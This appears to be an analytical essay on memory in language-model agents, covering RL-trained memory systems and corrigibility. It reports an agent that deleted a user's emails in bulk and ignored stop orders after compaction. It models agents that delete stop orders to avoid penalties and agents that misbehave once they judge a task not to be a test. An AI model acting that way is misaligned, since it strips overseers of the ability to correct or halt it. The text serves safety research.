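Memory-R1 uses one model to write notes and another to read them. The writer receives a new fact and the related notes, then chooses an operation and the text to store. The reader answers a question using the updated notes. The writer's reward is 1 if that answer exactly matches the expected one and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to label individual operations as right or wrong.

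Yan and colleagues try two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Both make a choice more likely if it led to a better result than expected. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected result, while GRPO samples several choices in the same situation and compares each choice's result with the average result.

Yan and colleagues first train the writer with the reader fixed, then train the reader with the writer fixed. The reader receives 60 notes, picks out the relevant ones and answers. This closely resembles one cycle of single policy updating, except that each stage improves a rule in many small steps and may stop short of the best rule.

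The training set has 152 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations spread over many sessions, and the test set has another 1,307. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a separate language model judges 62.7% of the GRPO version's answers correct, compared with 45.7% for mem0. Reinforcement learning may explain only a small part of this difference, since a version that learned by imitating GPT-5's choices reaches 58.8%, slightly more than the PPO version's 57.5%.

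In *Mem-α*, Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025) train only the agent that writes the memory. This agent reads a long text in chunks. At each chunk, it sees the new text and its current memory and can insert, update or delete several notes. The memory consists of a short summary that is always in view, a list of facts and a list of dated events. After the last chunk, a fixed keyword search finds notes for each question, and a fixed model answers it.

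The writer's reward has four parts: the accuracy of the answers, the share of memory commands that run correctly, a bonus for keeping the memory short, and another model's assessment of whether the notes are valid. Wang, Takanobu and colleagues use GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 562 examples. Its average score on seven validation tasks rises from 0.389 to 0.642, while GPT-4.1-mini scores 0.517 with the same memory system. The training texts contain at most 30,000 tokens (words and word fragments). On MemoryAgentBench, where some texts are more than ten times as long, the trained agent scores 0.592, compared with 0.502 for a system that searches the original text.

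A writer trained this way learns what one reader needs for one set of questions. *CMI-Mem* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that information outside those questions may have little or no effect on training, even if it would help with another task. We would expect this from influence diagrams, in which the value of a memory depends on the later decisions that use it.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues therefore also reward each note for the information it adds. The extra reward is based on the conditional mutual information *I*(*C*; *m* | *M*), where *C* is the new conversation, *m* the note and *M* the existing memory. This is high if the note captures something about the conversation that the existing notes don't contain. To estimate it, they represent each text as a list of numbers and remove the part they can predict from the existing notes. They then measure how similar the remainders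 of the note and the conversation are.

A note can be informative without being useful for any decision. On the LongMemEval benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model answers 53.3% of questions correctly without training and only 45.0% after training on the information reward alone. Training on question answering alone raises accuracy to 56.5%, and training on both rewards raises it to 67.0%. The information reward seems to help the model find useful notes to write, but only when training also rewards correct answers to later questions.

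### One model that writes and reads

In Yu and colleagues' AgeMem system, one model both manages the memory and answers the questions. It can add, update and delete stored notes, retrieve them into its context, and summarise the context or filter parts of it out.

Each training run has three stages:

1. The agent has a casual conversation that contains useful facts, and it can store what it likes.
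2. Its context resets but its notes remain. It then receives irrelevant messages, which it can filter out or summarise.
3. It receives a question and has to answer it using its notes.

Because of the reset, facts from the first stage can reach the last one only through the notes, as in the database job. Yu and colleagues write that the question stays hidden during the first stage, but their printed algorithm lists it as part of what the agent sees. This matters because an agent that knows the question only has to store the answer, while one that doesn't has to weigh the possible questions, like the agent that stores one bit about two coins.

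Training uses a version of GRPO that compares several complete runs of the same task. Every choice in a run receives the same credit, so a good final answer also reinforces the storing decisions at the start. Training therefore changes the rules for storing and answering together, unlike single policy updating.

Yu and colleagues train AgeMem only on HotpotQA, a set of questions with supporting facts, and test it on that set and on four benchmarks of simulated tasks. Training raises the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 33.4 to 42.0, while the best rival memory system scores 37.1. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it rises from 45.6 to 54.3, and the best rival scores 45.7.

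| System | What the agent sees when it stores | Can it delete notes? | Which rules training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-R1 | One new fact and related notes | Yes | Storing first, then answering |
| Mem-α | A chunk of text and the current memory | Yes | Storing only |
| CMI-Mem | A new session and related notes | No | Storing only |
| AgeMem | Its context and stored notes | Yes | Storing and answering together |

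### Do trained agents learn when to delete?

Before training, AgeMem almost never deletes a note. After training, it deletes an average of 0.08 notes per run with the larger model and 0.22 with the smaller one. The reward includes a fixed bonus for any run with an update or deletion, whether or not the change helps, so the increase may come from the bonus rather than from the agent learning when forgetting is useful.

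Yu and colleagues also trained a version whose reward depended only on the answer. It made fewer memory calls, 3.9 per run instead of 4.9, and its answers were somewhat worse. These counts combine all types of memory call, so they don't show whether the agent would still delete notes without the bonus.

None of the main experiments on Memory-R1, Mem-α and AgeMem removes only the delete command. CMI-Mem has no delete command, but it can overwrite or merge notes, or skip recording something. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' tests, its 4-billion-parameter version outscores Memory-R1 on all three benchmarks, but the two systems differ in too many ways for this to show whether deletion helps. Wang, Takanobu and colleagues leave contradictory information out of Mem-α's training because they consider the existing tests of how agents handle it unrealistic, so the agent gets little practice with some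 of the cases where deletion should be most useful.

Training has a clearer effect on how much the agents store. AgeMem's larger model adds 1.64 notes per run after training, up from 0.92. Mem-α's memory grows from an average of 3,900 tokens to 7,900, for texts of about 11,000. This fits the theory. In these tests, storage reduces the agent's reward only slightly and its notes don't have to influence a later self with different preferences, so the agent has few reasons to forget.

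### Putting a price on memory

Mem-α's bonus for a short memory works like a penalty on storage. The bonus is 0 when the memory is as long as the original text and 1 when the memory is empty. Wang, Takanobu and colleagues multiply this bonus by a weight and train a separate agent for each weight.

| Weight on a short memory | Average score | Average memory (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.630 | 7,900 |
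| 0.05 | 0.642 | 7,900 |
| 0.2 | 0.525 | 4,700 |
| 0.4 | 0.509 | 3,600 |

As the theory predicts, agents store less when memory use is penalized more heavily. An optimal agent would also drop a note only if the reduction in the penalty exceeded the loss in accuracy, which we can check using the published figures. On a classification task called TREC-C, raising the penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts the memory from 4,000 tokens to 400. At the higher weight, this cut reduces the penalty by about 0.18 and accuracy by only 0.11, so it is worthwhile.

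On another classification task, NLU, the agent makes a similar cut, from 6,500 tokens to 800. The saving adds about 0.19 to its reward, but the score falls by 0.48, from 0.658 to 0.176, so the agent would have earned far more reward by keeping the notes. Averaged over all seven tasks, the agent trained at a weight of 0.05 would earn about 0.03 more than the agent trained at 0.2 if both were rewarded at a weight of 0.2. These calculations leave out the rewards for valid notes and working commands, but they suggest that the agent learned a general habit of storing little and applied it where it did harm.

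Training also matters less than the choice of model in some comparisons. When DeepSeek-V4-flash runs CMI-Mem's memory system from instructions alone, it answers 83.0% of LongMemEval questions correctly, compared with 67.0% for the trained 4-billion-parameter model. Results from small trained models may therefore be weak evidence of how larger models manage their memory.

### Could the writer and reader settle on a poor convention?

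The two-coin problem shows how training the writer first could go wrong. Storing coin X is worth 4.4 and storing coin Y is worth 4.3, provided the reader makes good use of the bit. Suppose the writer stores X with probability *s* and otherwise stores Y. The reader repeats the bit whenever the question is about Y. If the question is about X, it repeats the bit with probability *r* and otherwise says "heads". The expected utility is then

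4.3 − 1.4*s* + 1.5*sr*.

With a fixed reader, storing X more often helps only if *r* is above 14/15, or about 93%. If the reader repeats the bit for half of the questions about X, the writer learns to store only Y. Training the reader afterwards leaves the pair at 4.3, because the bit no longer contains any information about X.

Training both rules together can avoid this. Suppose *s* and *r* both start at 1/2 and each moves in small steps, in proportion to how fast expected utility rises with it. The writer at first stores X less often, but the reader learns to use the bit quickly enough that storing X becomes worthwhile, and expected utility reaches 4.4. If *r* starts at 0 instead, the writer stops storing X too soon, and expected utility ends at 4.3. So the theory predicts that joint training, as in AgeMem, will sometimes find a better convention than separate training.

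Yan and colleagues' results show that how much training a reader helps can depend heavily on the writer. Training the reader adds 5 percentage points to judged accuracy when a Llama model writes the notes, and almost 16 points when GPT-4o-mini does. They train the reader and writer separately because rewards are sparse and joint training might be unstable, but suggest that joint training could improve coordination.

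Some results also suggest that rewarding only correct answers can leave a writer with poor note-taking habits. In one version of CMI-Mem, each note links to the part of the conversation it came from. This version answers 55.0% of LongMemEval questions correctly before training and 53.3% after training on question answering alone. Adding the information reward raises accuracy to 68.5%. Mem-α's average score falls from 0.642 to 0.543 when its reward no longer includes the judgment of the notes themselves.

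Either a poor convention or slow learning would explain these results. With a reward for each note, the writer learns sooner which choices were good, which would help even if the writer and reader were not stuck in a poor convention. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train several writer-reader pairs from different starting points and then swap their readers. If readers did best with the writers they had trained with, the pairs would have learned different conventions. Researchers could then check whether joint training improves a pair that had stopped improving under separate training.

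None of these studies was designed to test the theory in this way. Yu and colleagues argue that storing and answering are too loosely connected when they are trained separately, but their main comparison with other memory systems doesn't include a version of AgeMem trained that way.

Arbitrary conventions are probably rarer in these systems than in the coin problem, because a language model already understands a note that says "Andrew has two dogs", whereas a bit has no meaning until the agent adopts a rule for it. The more likely failure is that the writer leaves out facts the reader doesn't use, so the reader never learns to use them. A fixed reader also can't learn what a missing note means. It could follow the plan from the database job only if it already took a missing line to mean format B.

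### Extra information can make answers worse

An optimal agent can ignore information it doesn't need, but language models often can't. Wang, Takanobu and colleagues compare answering from their agent's notes with answering from the full text, using the same 32-billion-parameter model for both. The texts in the seven validation tasks generally fit in the model's context, but the model averages only 0.588 with the full text, compared with 0.642 with the notes. If we treat the full-text score divided by the notes score as a value of recall, it is about 0.92, below the minimum of 1 for an optimal agent. The model still does better with the full text on two of the seven tasks.

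Memory-R1's reader also has slightly higher judged accuracy when it first picks out the relevant notes (62.7%) than when it skips this step (60.1%).

This problem can also affect an agent in the middle of a task. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe "behavioural state decay", in which information stops influencing an agent's decisions even though it may still be in the context. They add a second model that watches the agent work. At fixed intervals, this model updates a set of notes and decides whether to send the agent a short reminder. They report that selective reminders work better than sending one every time or showing the agent all the notes.

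In a diagram of this system, the reminder is a memory node, which can take the value "no reminder". The second model also keeps a record of progress that the working agent never sees, so an arrow runs from that record to later reminders, but none runs from it to the agent's actions.

The share of command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rises from 37.6% to 45.9% when Claude Opus 4.6 writes the reminders. Some of this gain may come from using a stronger model to monitor a weaker one, since the gain is smaller, at 2.4 percentage points, when Opus 4.6 does both jobs. Wu and colleagues also trained an open model to write reminders while keeping the working agent fixed, and report that its gains partly carried over to Terminal-Bench.

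### Can an agent forget that it has already acted?

A language-model agent is absent-minded if it could see exactly the same text at two decisions in one run, like the agent with the unlogged invoice. This can happen after a restart if the agent had recorded no progress, or after compaction if the summary leaves out a completed step.

Parallel copies of an agent raise a similar problem. If two copies receive the same request to pay an invoice and can't see each other's work, neither knows whether the other has already paid it. They are like two members of Isbell's organisation with identical briefings. A shared log would help only if each copy reserved the job before starting it.

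Memory-R1 can produce a harmless case of imperfect recall. Suppose the writer receives an unimportant fact and changes nothing. If the same fact comes up again and the search returns the same notes, the writer's input is identical both times, so it has no way to distinguish the second decision from the first. This does no damage because the writer leaves the notes unchanged again. A note added the first time would have distinguished the two occasions.

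How a model chooses its output also matters. Yan and colleagues' models sample at random during training but always pick the most likely output in tests. An agent that always picks the most likely output will, in principle, make the same choice whenever it sees the same text, so it would always fail with the unlogged invoice, where choosing at random does better.

Wu and colleagues report that agents repeat work. An agent may see a command fail and later try a nearly identical one, or diagnose an error and later treat it as new. This isn't always absent-mindedness in the strict sense, because the earlier attempt may still be in the context. In that case, the agent resembles the driver who has a clear picture of every exit but doesn't recognise the one in front of him. The notes in Wu and colleagues' system record failed attempts, much like the mark on the driver's card. It is unclear how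 much of the improvement on Terminal-Bench comes from avoiding repetition, since the reminders also cover forgotten requirements and unfinished work.

This evidence concerns repeated work and doesn't show how an agent reasons when it knows it may be repeating itself. An experiment could give a model the driver's problem, reset its context after each exit and compare its rate of continuing with the optimal 2/3. The experiment would also have to vary the payoffs and the story, because a model may have read the published solution.

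### What retrieval and weights add

In a simple influence diagram, a stored value always reaches the decision its arrow points to. In these systems, a stored note reaches the decision only if a search retrieves it. Mem-α's reader receives only the notes that best match the question's keywords, and AgeMem typically retrieves three to five notes at a time. A search may therefore miss a badly worded note for one question and find it for the next.

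Each note in CMI-Mem links to its source, so the reader can see the original words as well as the summary. Shortening a note therefore has less effect on what the reader can learn, as long as the search still finds the note.

The models' weights also carry information from one decision to the next. They contain the trained habits that determine what the agent writes and how it interprets its notes. This partly answers Piccione and Rubinstein's question about whether an agent remembers its strategy. AgeMem doesn't need a note explaining its storing rule, because training can fit the way it reads notes to the way it writes them. But it may be unable to state that rule or to notice when a developer's software has removed a note for another reason.

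A system may also store a new fact correctly in its notes and still contradict it when answering, because the answering model can rely on facts in its weights instead. On MemoryAgentBench's test of selective forgetting, CMI-Mem scores 31 with a 4-billion-parameter writer and 66 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues warn that the score also depends on the answering model, which can override facts the test places in the conversation.

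## Would such an agent remember a human correction?

When a user tells an agent to stop or to change how it works, her message enters the agent's context like any other text. If the agent has to act on the message hours later, the message must survive every deletion and summary in between. Otherwise the agent may disobey it, even if the agent follows every order still in its context.

### What corrigibility requires

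Soares and colleagues introduced the term corrigibility in 2015 for an agent's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote their definition, which has four parts:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
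3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or creates new agents.

The definition has no clause about memory, but its fourth part seems to cover an agent that edits its own notes. If the agent deletes an order before its next session starts, it has in effect created a successor that nobody has corrected.

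Soares and colleagues also set conditions for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button. As *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) summarises them, the function must give the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button, but no reason to prevent a press or to cause one. Otherwise the agent should pursue its normal goal. In their model, the function takes the agent's whole history as input, so a press affects utility even if the agent has forgotten it. A reward based only on the agent's current notes would not have this property.

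### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives one reason an agent might accept shutdown. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants what the human wants, but only the human knows how much the action is worth to her.

Suppose the action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the average value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. If it waits, she lets it act only when the action is worth 10, so the average is 8. For an action of unknown value *U*, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than E[*U*] or 0. The robot gains from waiting only because it doesn't know whether the action is good or bad for her.

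The human may also know less than the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. Her assistant doesn't, but it has code to delete the files and knows which version that code is for. The four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and the table gives the payoff to both of them if the code runs.

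| User's version | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0, the average rises to 7/4. So even when the user is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the assistant, the best plan may not let her decide every time.

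Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer in optimal play if it knows nothing relevant that the user doesn't know. They also prove that a less informed assistant sometimes defers less, so forgetting can reduce deference. For example, suppose that on version 1.0 a dangerous script yields −10, a risky one −1 and a useful one 3, while on version 2.0 every script yields 1. Not running a script yields 0, and all six combinations of type and version are equally likely. An assistant that knows the type but not the version should run useful scripts and ask about the others. The user, who sees only the version, refuses on 1.0 in case the script is dangerous. If the assistant forgets the difference between risky and useful scripts, running one of them yields 1 on average and asking yields 0.5, so it stops asking about the risky ones.

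### Adding a memory node

In both games, the human's decision takes effect immediately, so the agent never has to remember it. We can study an order that the agent must act on later by putting a memory node between the order and the action.

Suppose an agent works on a task in two sessions, and a stop order arrives during the first with probability 0.2. The agent can keep the order in its notes or delete it. Its context then resets, so the order can affect the second session only through the notes. In that session, the agent can continue, which earns 10, or stop, which earns 0. Three versions of the example differ in the penalty for continuing after a stop order.

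| Cost of disobeying | What the agent does if it finds an order | Value of keeping orders | Value of deleting orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Continues | 10 | 10 |
| 15 on average, whether or not the order is in the notes | Stops | 8 | 7 |
| 15, but only if the order is in the notes | Stops | 8 | 10 |

When disobedience carries no penalty, the agent continues regardless of what its notes contain. Remembering the order therefore has no value to it, and if storing the order uses any resources, the agent has a reason to delete it.

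When disobedience always carries a penalty of 15, continuing after an order yields 10 − 15 = −5, so an agent that finds the order stops. It earns 10 on the four tasks in five that bring no order, for an average of 8. An agent that deletes orders cannot tell whether it received one, so it does best to continue every time, for an average of 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 7. Remembering therefore raises the average by 1. The numbers are the same as in the off-switch game above, where the action was worth 10 or −5 and waiting for the human raised the average from 7 to 8.

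When disobedience brings a penalty of 15 only if the order is on record, an agent that keeps orders still stops when it finds one and earns 8. But if it deletes the order, it can continue without a penalty and earn 10. This could happen if a reviewer judges the agent by comparing its actions with its notes. If she discovers a deleted order with probability *r* and then imposes the same penalty, deleting is worth 10 − 3*r*, so the agent keeps its orders only if *r* is above 2/3.

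In the second and third versions, the agent stops whenever it sees an order, but in one version it keeps orders and in the other it deletes them. A tester who showed it an order and watched what it did could not tell the two versions apart. An agent keeps a correction only to the extent that its objective makes the correction useful later, so an agent that obeys a correction may still delete it.

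Even an agent that loses utility by disobeying may not value orders enough to store them. If disobeying lowers its utility by *d*, with *d* between 10 and 50, the ability to remember orders is worth 0.2(*d* − 10). At *d* = 12, the agent would still obey an order it could see, but remembering orders is worth only 0.4. By the usual keep-or-delete rule, it would not set aside space for them if doing so lowered its utility by 0.5 on every task.

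### Definitions of human control

Carey and Everitt define human control with an influence diagram whose arrows also show what causes what. The agent's first decision may influence whether the human asks it to shut down. Its second decision affects whether it shuts down, and that outcome affects the human's utility. In their example, a chatbot that aims to keep its user talking could manipulate her into not asking it to stop, or it could open a new chat window after she asks.

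Let *H* = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown and *S* = 0 that the agent shuts down. The agent is obedient if

P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1,

where do(*H* = 0) means that we set the request to "shut down" ourselves, whatever the human would otherwise have asked for. This condition concerns the request itself, not the agent's later record of it. If we add a memory node between the request and the second decision, an agent that deletes the request and carries on is disobedient. A weaker condition, that the agent shuts down whenever it finds a request in its notes, would wrongly pass the third agent in the table.

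Obedience does not protect a human who gives the wrong instructions. Carey and Everitt call the human vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever she should expect, given what she knows, to do worse by letting the agent continue. They call the agent cautious if shutting it down would leave her with an expected utility of at least zero, which stops it from making itself indispensable. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent gives her an expected utility of at least zero.

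The human might also change her mind. An agent is called non-obstructive if, after certain changes in her preferences and requests, she would still do at least as well as by shutting it down. If this must hold for all changes that leave her vigilant, it is equivalent to the agent being obedient and ensuring that she is vigilant. An agent that worked out her wishes in advance and ignored her requests could serve her well today but still fail this test.

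Some agents have no reason to prepare for an order before it arrives. Under an older proposal called utility indifference, the agent receives a compensating reward if the human orders it to shut down, so it neither seeks nor avoids the order. Before an order comes, it plans as if none will. Suppose maintaining a file for storing orders lowers the agent's reward for the task from 10 to 9. The agent deletes the file, and if an order then comes, a later session has no way to learn of it.

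An agent designed for causal indifference instead plans for both possibilities but ignores its influence on which one occurs. If it loses *k* by failing to shut down when ordered, it values keeping the file at 9 and deleting it at 10 − *k*, so it keeps the file if *k* is above 1. Carey and Everitt point out that such an agent still has no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

### When something else alters the memory

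The agent may also lose an order because a person or another program changes its memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring treat memory as part of the agent's environment, so the environment can alter it. They ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could detect such changes.

The agent can detect some changes to its memory by checking whether it would have taken the actions recorded there. Suppose it stops work only when someone tells it to. If its log shows that it stopped but contains no order, it can infer that something removed the order.

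Other changes leave no inconsistency for the agent to notice. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that lets the agent's history grow for a fixed number of steps, deletes the last half of those steps, changes the final remaining observation, and repeats the process. The agent would have taken every action left in the history, so it notices nothing, however often this happens. Similarly, an order can disappear without leaving an inconsistency if everything the agent did because of it disappears too.

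A reliable clock would reveal that steps are missing. But Orseau and Ring argue that an environment could swap in complete false histories of the right length, as long as it can predict how the agent would have acted. They think this would work without limit against some agents that maximise reward. They expect an agent that seeks knowledge to be harder to fool because its actions are harder to predict. They argue for these claims but don't fully prove them.

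They do prove that random choice can help. In one environment, the agent's memory looks the same at every step until the agent changes its action. A deterministic agent never does and earns nothing, while an agent that tosses a coin between two actions earns a reward half the time. This resembles the unlogged invoice, which an agent can handle only by choosing at random.

Orseau and Ring add that changing an agent's memory might be an especially effective way to change its behaviour. People can use this to correct an agent, but a fault in the software around the agent can also undo a correction.

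### Instructions lost in compaction

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that after compaction, the model no longer sees whatever the summary left out. In a widely reported case from February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. In posts reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in one inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails in bulk. She sent three messages telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and stopped it herself.

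Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old email from some of Yue's accounts. A summary without her new instruction could have made this inbox look like part of the same job. But the lost instruction is Yue's own explanation, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and thought she might have missed one. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later orders to stop.

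*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and had the same order not to act without approval. After about 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced its context, a step called compaction. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary omitted the order in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) in which the summary included it.

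They then inserted instructions, such as to show the user a draft before sending an email, into long conversations, tool-use sessions and research tasks, and tested how well other methods of compaction preserved them. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. Instructions survived more often if the text was shorter, if they came near its end, or if the user called them important. Results varied widely, with GPT-5.4-mini preserving between 6.7% and 98% of instructions depending on the setting.

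*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models that were given rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked to break them. No model broke a rule while it had its full context. After the context was compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rules in 30% of sessions. In the 81 of these sessions that were checked, they never broke a rule that was still in the summary, but they broke the rule 40% of the time when it was missing.

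Chen also gave some agents summaries that other models had written. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of sessions with its own summaries, but in 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke them in 93% of sessions with its own summaries, but in 13% with GLM's. How well a correction lasted depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the model that had to obey the correction, as one would expect if the two models are separate members of Isbell's team.

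Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies but by only 6 for safety rules such as not revealing secrets, which models often follow even without being told to. Training can store a general rule in the weights, but a user's correction may exist only in the context.

An agent can lose such a rule and still do its task well. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had frontier models rebuild existing programs under three rules, which banned copying the programs, using the internet and deriving the code from the original. The first compaction summary dropped about one rule on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. But for models with the largest context windows, compacting earlier, and so more often, made little difference to task scores. The agents could recover their progress from files on disk, whereas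 the rules appeared only in the opening message. In records of real coding sessions, instructions about how to work or what not to do disappeared during compaction about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

### Accident or choice?

These results don't show that the models dropped rules to escape them. Compaction ran automatically, and the summarising prompts were mostly about how to continue the task. Instructions also disappear under methods that involve no motive to escape them. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept only the five most recent turns, or used a small classifier to choose which words to keep, almost none of the instructions inserted at the start survived.

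Training could teach a model to drop orders that it at first lost only by accident. Salle and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model to summarise its own context as part of reinforcement learning. Suppose a model already obeys every order it sees, and training then rewards its summaries only for progress on the task. In the stop-order example, the model stops if its summary keeps the order, so the average reward is 8 for keeping orders and 10 for dropping them. Because the model obeys the orders it sees, training would favour summaries without the order, even if the model never reasoned about escaping it.

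Researchers could test whether an agent has learned to drop rules by varying how much a rule hinders the task while keeping its length, wording and position as similar as possible. If the agent loses rules by accident, it should keep those that hinder the task about as often as harmless ones. If it loses rules that hinder the task more often, and the difference grows with training, it has probably learned to drop them.

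### Valuing corrections and repeating them

The second agent in the table values being corrected, so it has a reason to remember a stop order, but only if it trusts the orders enough. Suppose it thinks that some stop orders are mistaken and that it loses nothing by disobeying those. Once it believes that a third of them are mistaken, it loses only 10 on average by disobeying, no more than it gains by continuing. It then has no reason to remember an order. Carey and Everitt warn that agents of the kind in the off-switch game may ignore instructions if the human is less than fully rational or if the agent starts with inaccurate beliefs. An agent with inaccurate beliefs may therefore discard a correction that would have fixed them.

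*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result also assumes an agent that already tries to maximise the human's utility, and building such an agent is a difficult open problem. The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates. For an update to last over many sessions, the modified goal would also have to give the agent a reason to keep a record of it.

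Carey and Everitt suggest making obedience a constraint instead of something the agent weighs against its reward. In all three versions of the stop-order example, the agent would then have to keep the order and stop, although this would lower its earnings from 10 to 8 in the first and third. But their full method requires the agent to be cautious and ensure vigilance, both of which are defined in terms of the human's true utility. They acknowledge that a designer who knew this utility could instead build an agent to maximise it.

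Another reply is that the agent doesn't need to remember an order if its software supplies it again at every step. Repeating the order once may not be enough. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues restated it in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. They had more success with a small model that reads each user message and copies any standing instructions to a separate list, which the software adds to the context after compaction. In tests with two possible answers, agents followed the instructions 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% after ordinary compaction. Chen restored the exact wording of each rule after every compaction and found no violations in the same seven models. This took about 47 tokens. In a separate test with three models, the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions.

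If the software stores the order and repeats it, the third agent in the table gains nothing by deleting its own copy, so it stops and earns 8. The first agent still ignores the order, because repetition only helps with agents that obey the orders they see.

The software also has to identify which messages are orders. Chen notes that restoring rules in this way works only if someone can extract them as explicit text, which leaves out anything the user only implied. The software must also detect when an order ends. Yue's instruction applied only until she approved, so a list that kept the instruction but missed the approval would leave the agent refusing to delete anything.

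## Can limits on memory help people correct and test an agent?

Software that stores a correction and repeats it gives people control over part of an agent's memory. People can use similar control to remove information, so that the agent can't build on what it learned in earlier tasks or can't tell a test from real work. The agent could also delete information from its own memory, such as a password that would let it block a shutdown. In an influence diagram, these cases differ mainly in who sets the value of the memory node.

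| Arrangement | Who controls the memory node | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting the memory between tasks | The people who run the agent | Nothing else carries the information into the next task |
| Hiding whether a task is a test | The testers | Any cue the agent could find in real use also turns up in tests, and testers can recognise misconduct |
| Discarding information that would help it resist correction | The agent | The agent wants to discard it, and people can check that no copy remains |

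### Resetting the memory between tasks

If people reset an agent after every task, each task starts from the same state. The agent can't continue a scheme that depends on what it learned in earlier tasks, and a false instruction it picked up from a web page can't reach the next task. Resets also make tests more informative, because the agent begins each real task in the state that testers examined. An agent with months of notes may behave quite differently from the version they tested.

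Memory resets don't stop a scheme that requires no memory of the past. An agent can follow the rule "misbehave when the supervisor is away" if the present task shows that she is away. A reset also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an agent that worked out such a rule once may work it out again, much as the absent-minded driver can recalculate his plan at every exit.

Resetting an agent's memory also erases the corrections people have given it. Suppose an agent mislabels refunds in one task out of four, and each mistake does 8 units of damage. If the agent has a lasting memory, one explanation from a user can stop the mislabeling. If people keep resetting it, the damage averages 2 units per task for as long as they use the agent, so resets are worthwhile only if they prevent more than 2 units of harm per task.

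People could instead add each correction to the agent's starting text. But then they have to decide which corrections apply to future tasks, and every addition changes the starting state they tested.

Old observations can also affect an agent's later decisions after a reset clears its notes. The agent in the database job leaves traces in the new database, the comments in its scripts and the program's logs, and another agent that kept its memory may tell it what happened. Removing all these sources of information could make the agent useless for long projects, since a session can't continue earlier work that it can't read.

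Research on safe interruptibility instead lets the agent keep its memory. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong study agents that learn from rewards while people sometimes override their actions. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 10 for fetching boxes from outside and 6 for sorting boxes indoors. People stop half of its trips outside because of rain, and it earns nothing for those trips. If the robot averages its past rewards, it values a trip outside at 5 and learns to stay indoors. A safely interruptible robot learns what each choice would earn without interruptions, so it still prefers to go outside.

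Orseau and Armstrong show that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already has this property. It values each action as if the agent will take the best available action next, even if a person then makes the agent do something else. But a robot that learns this way doesn't learn from the interruption that it should stay out of the rain. The result also covers only what an agent learns from past interruptions, so an agent that can reason about its operators might still foresee the next one and try to prevent it.

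### Hiding whether a task is a test

An agent that recognises tests can behave well only while people are testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with software that detected emissions tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* points out that effective testing also requires the agent to forget whether it has acted in a simulation before. An agent that remembers finishing its tests can infer that the present task is real. If it can't remember, and the tasks look alike, the tests and the real task belong to one information set, as the driver's two exits do.

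Suppose misconduct gains the agent 8 in real use and loses it 10 in a test, while good behaviour earns 0 in both. If the agent gives probability *t* to being in a test, misconduct is worth

8(1 − *t*) − 10*t* = 8 − 18*t*.

The agent therefore behaves if *t* is at least 8/18, or 4/9. For example, misconduct is worth −1 at *t* = 0.5, so the agent behaves, but 0.8 at *t* = 0.4, so it misbehaves.

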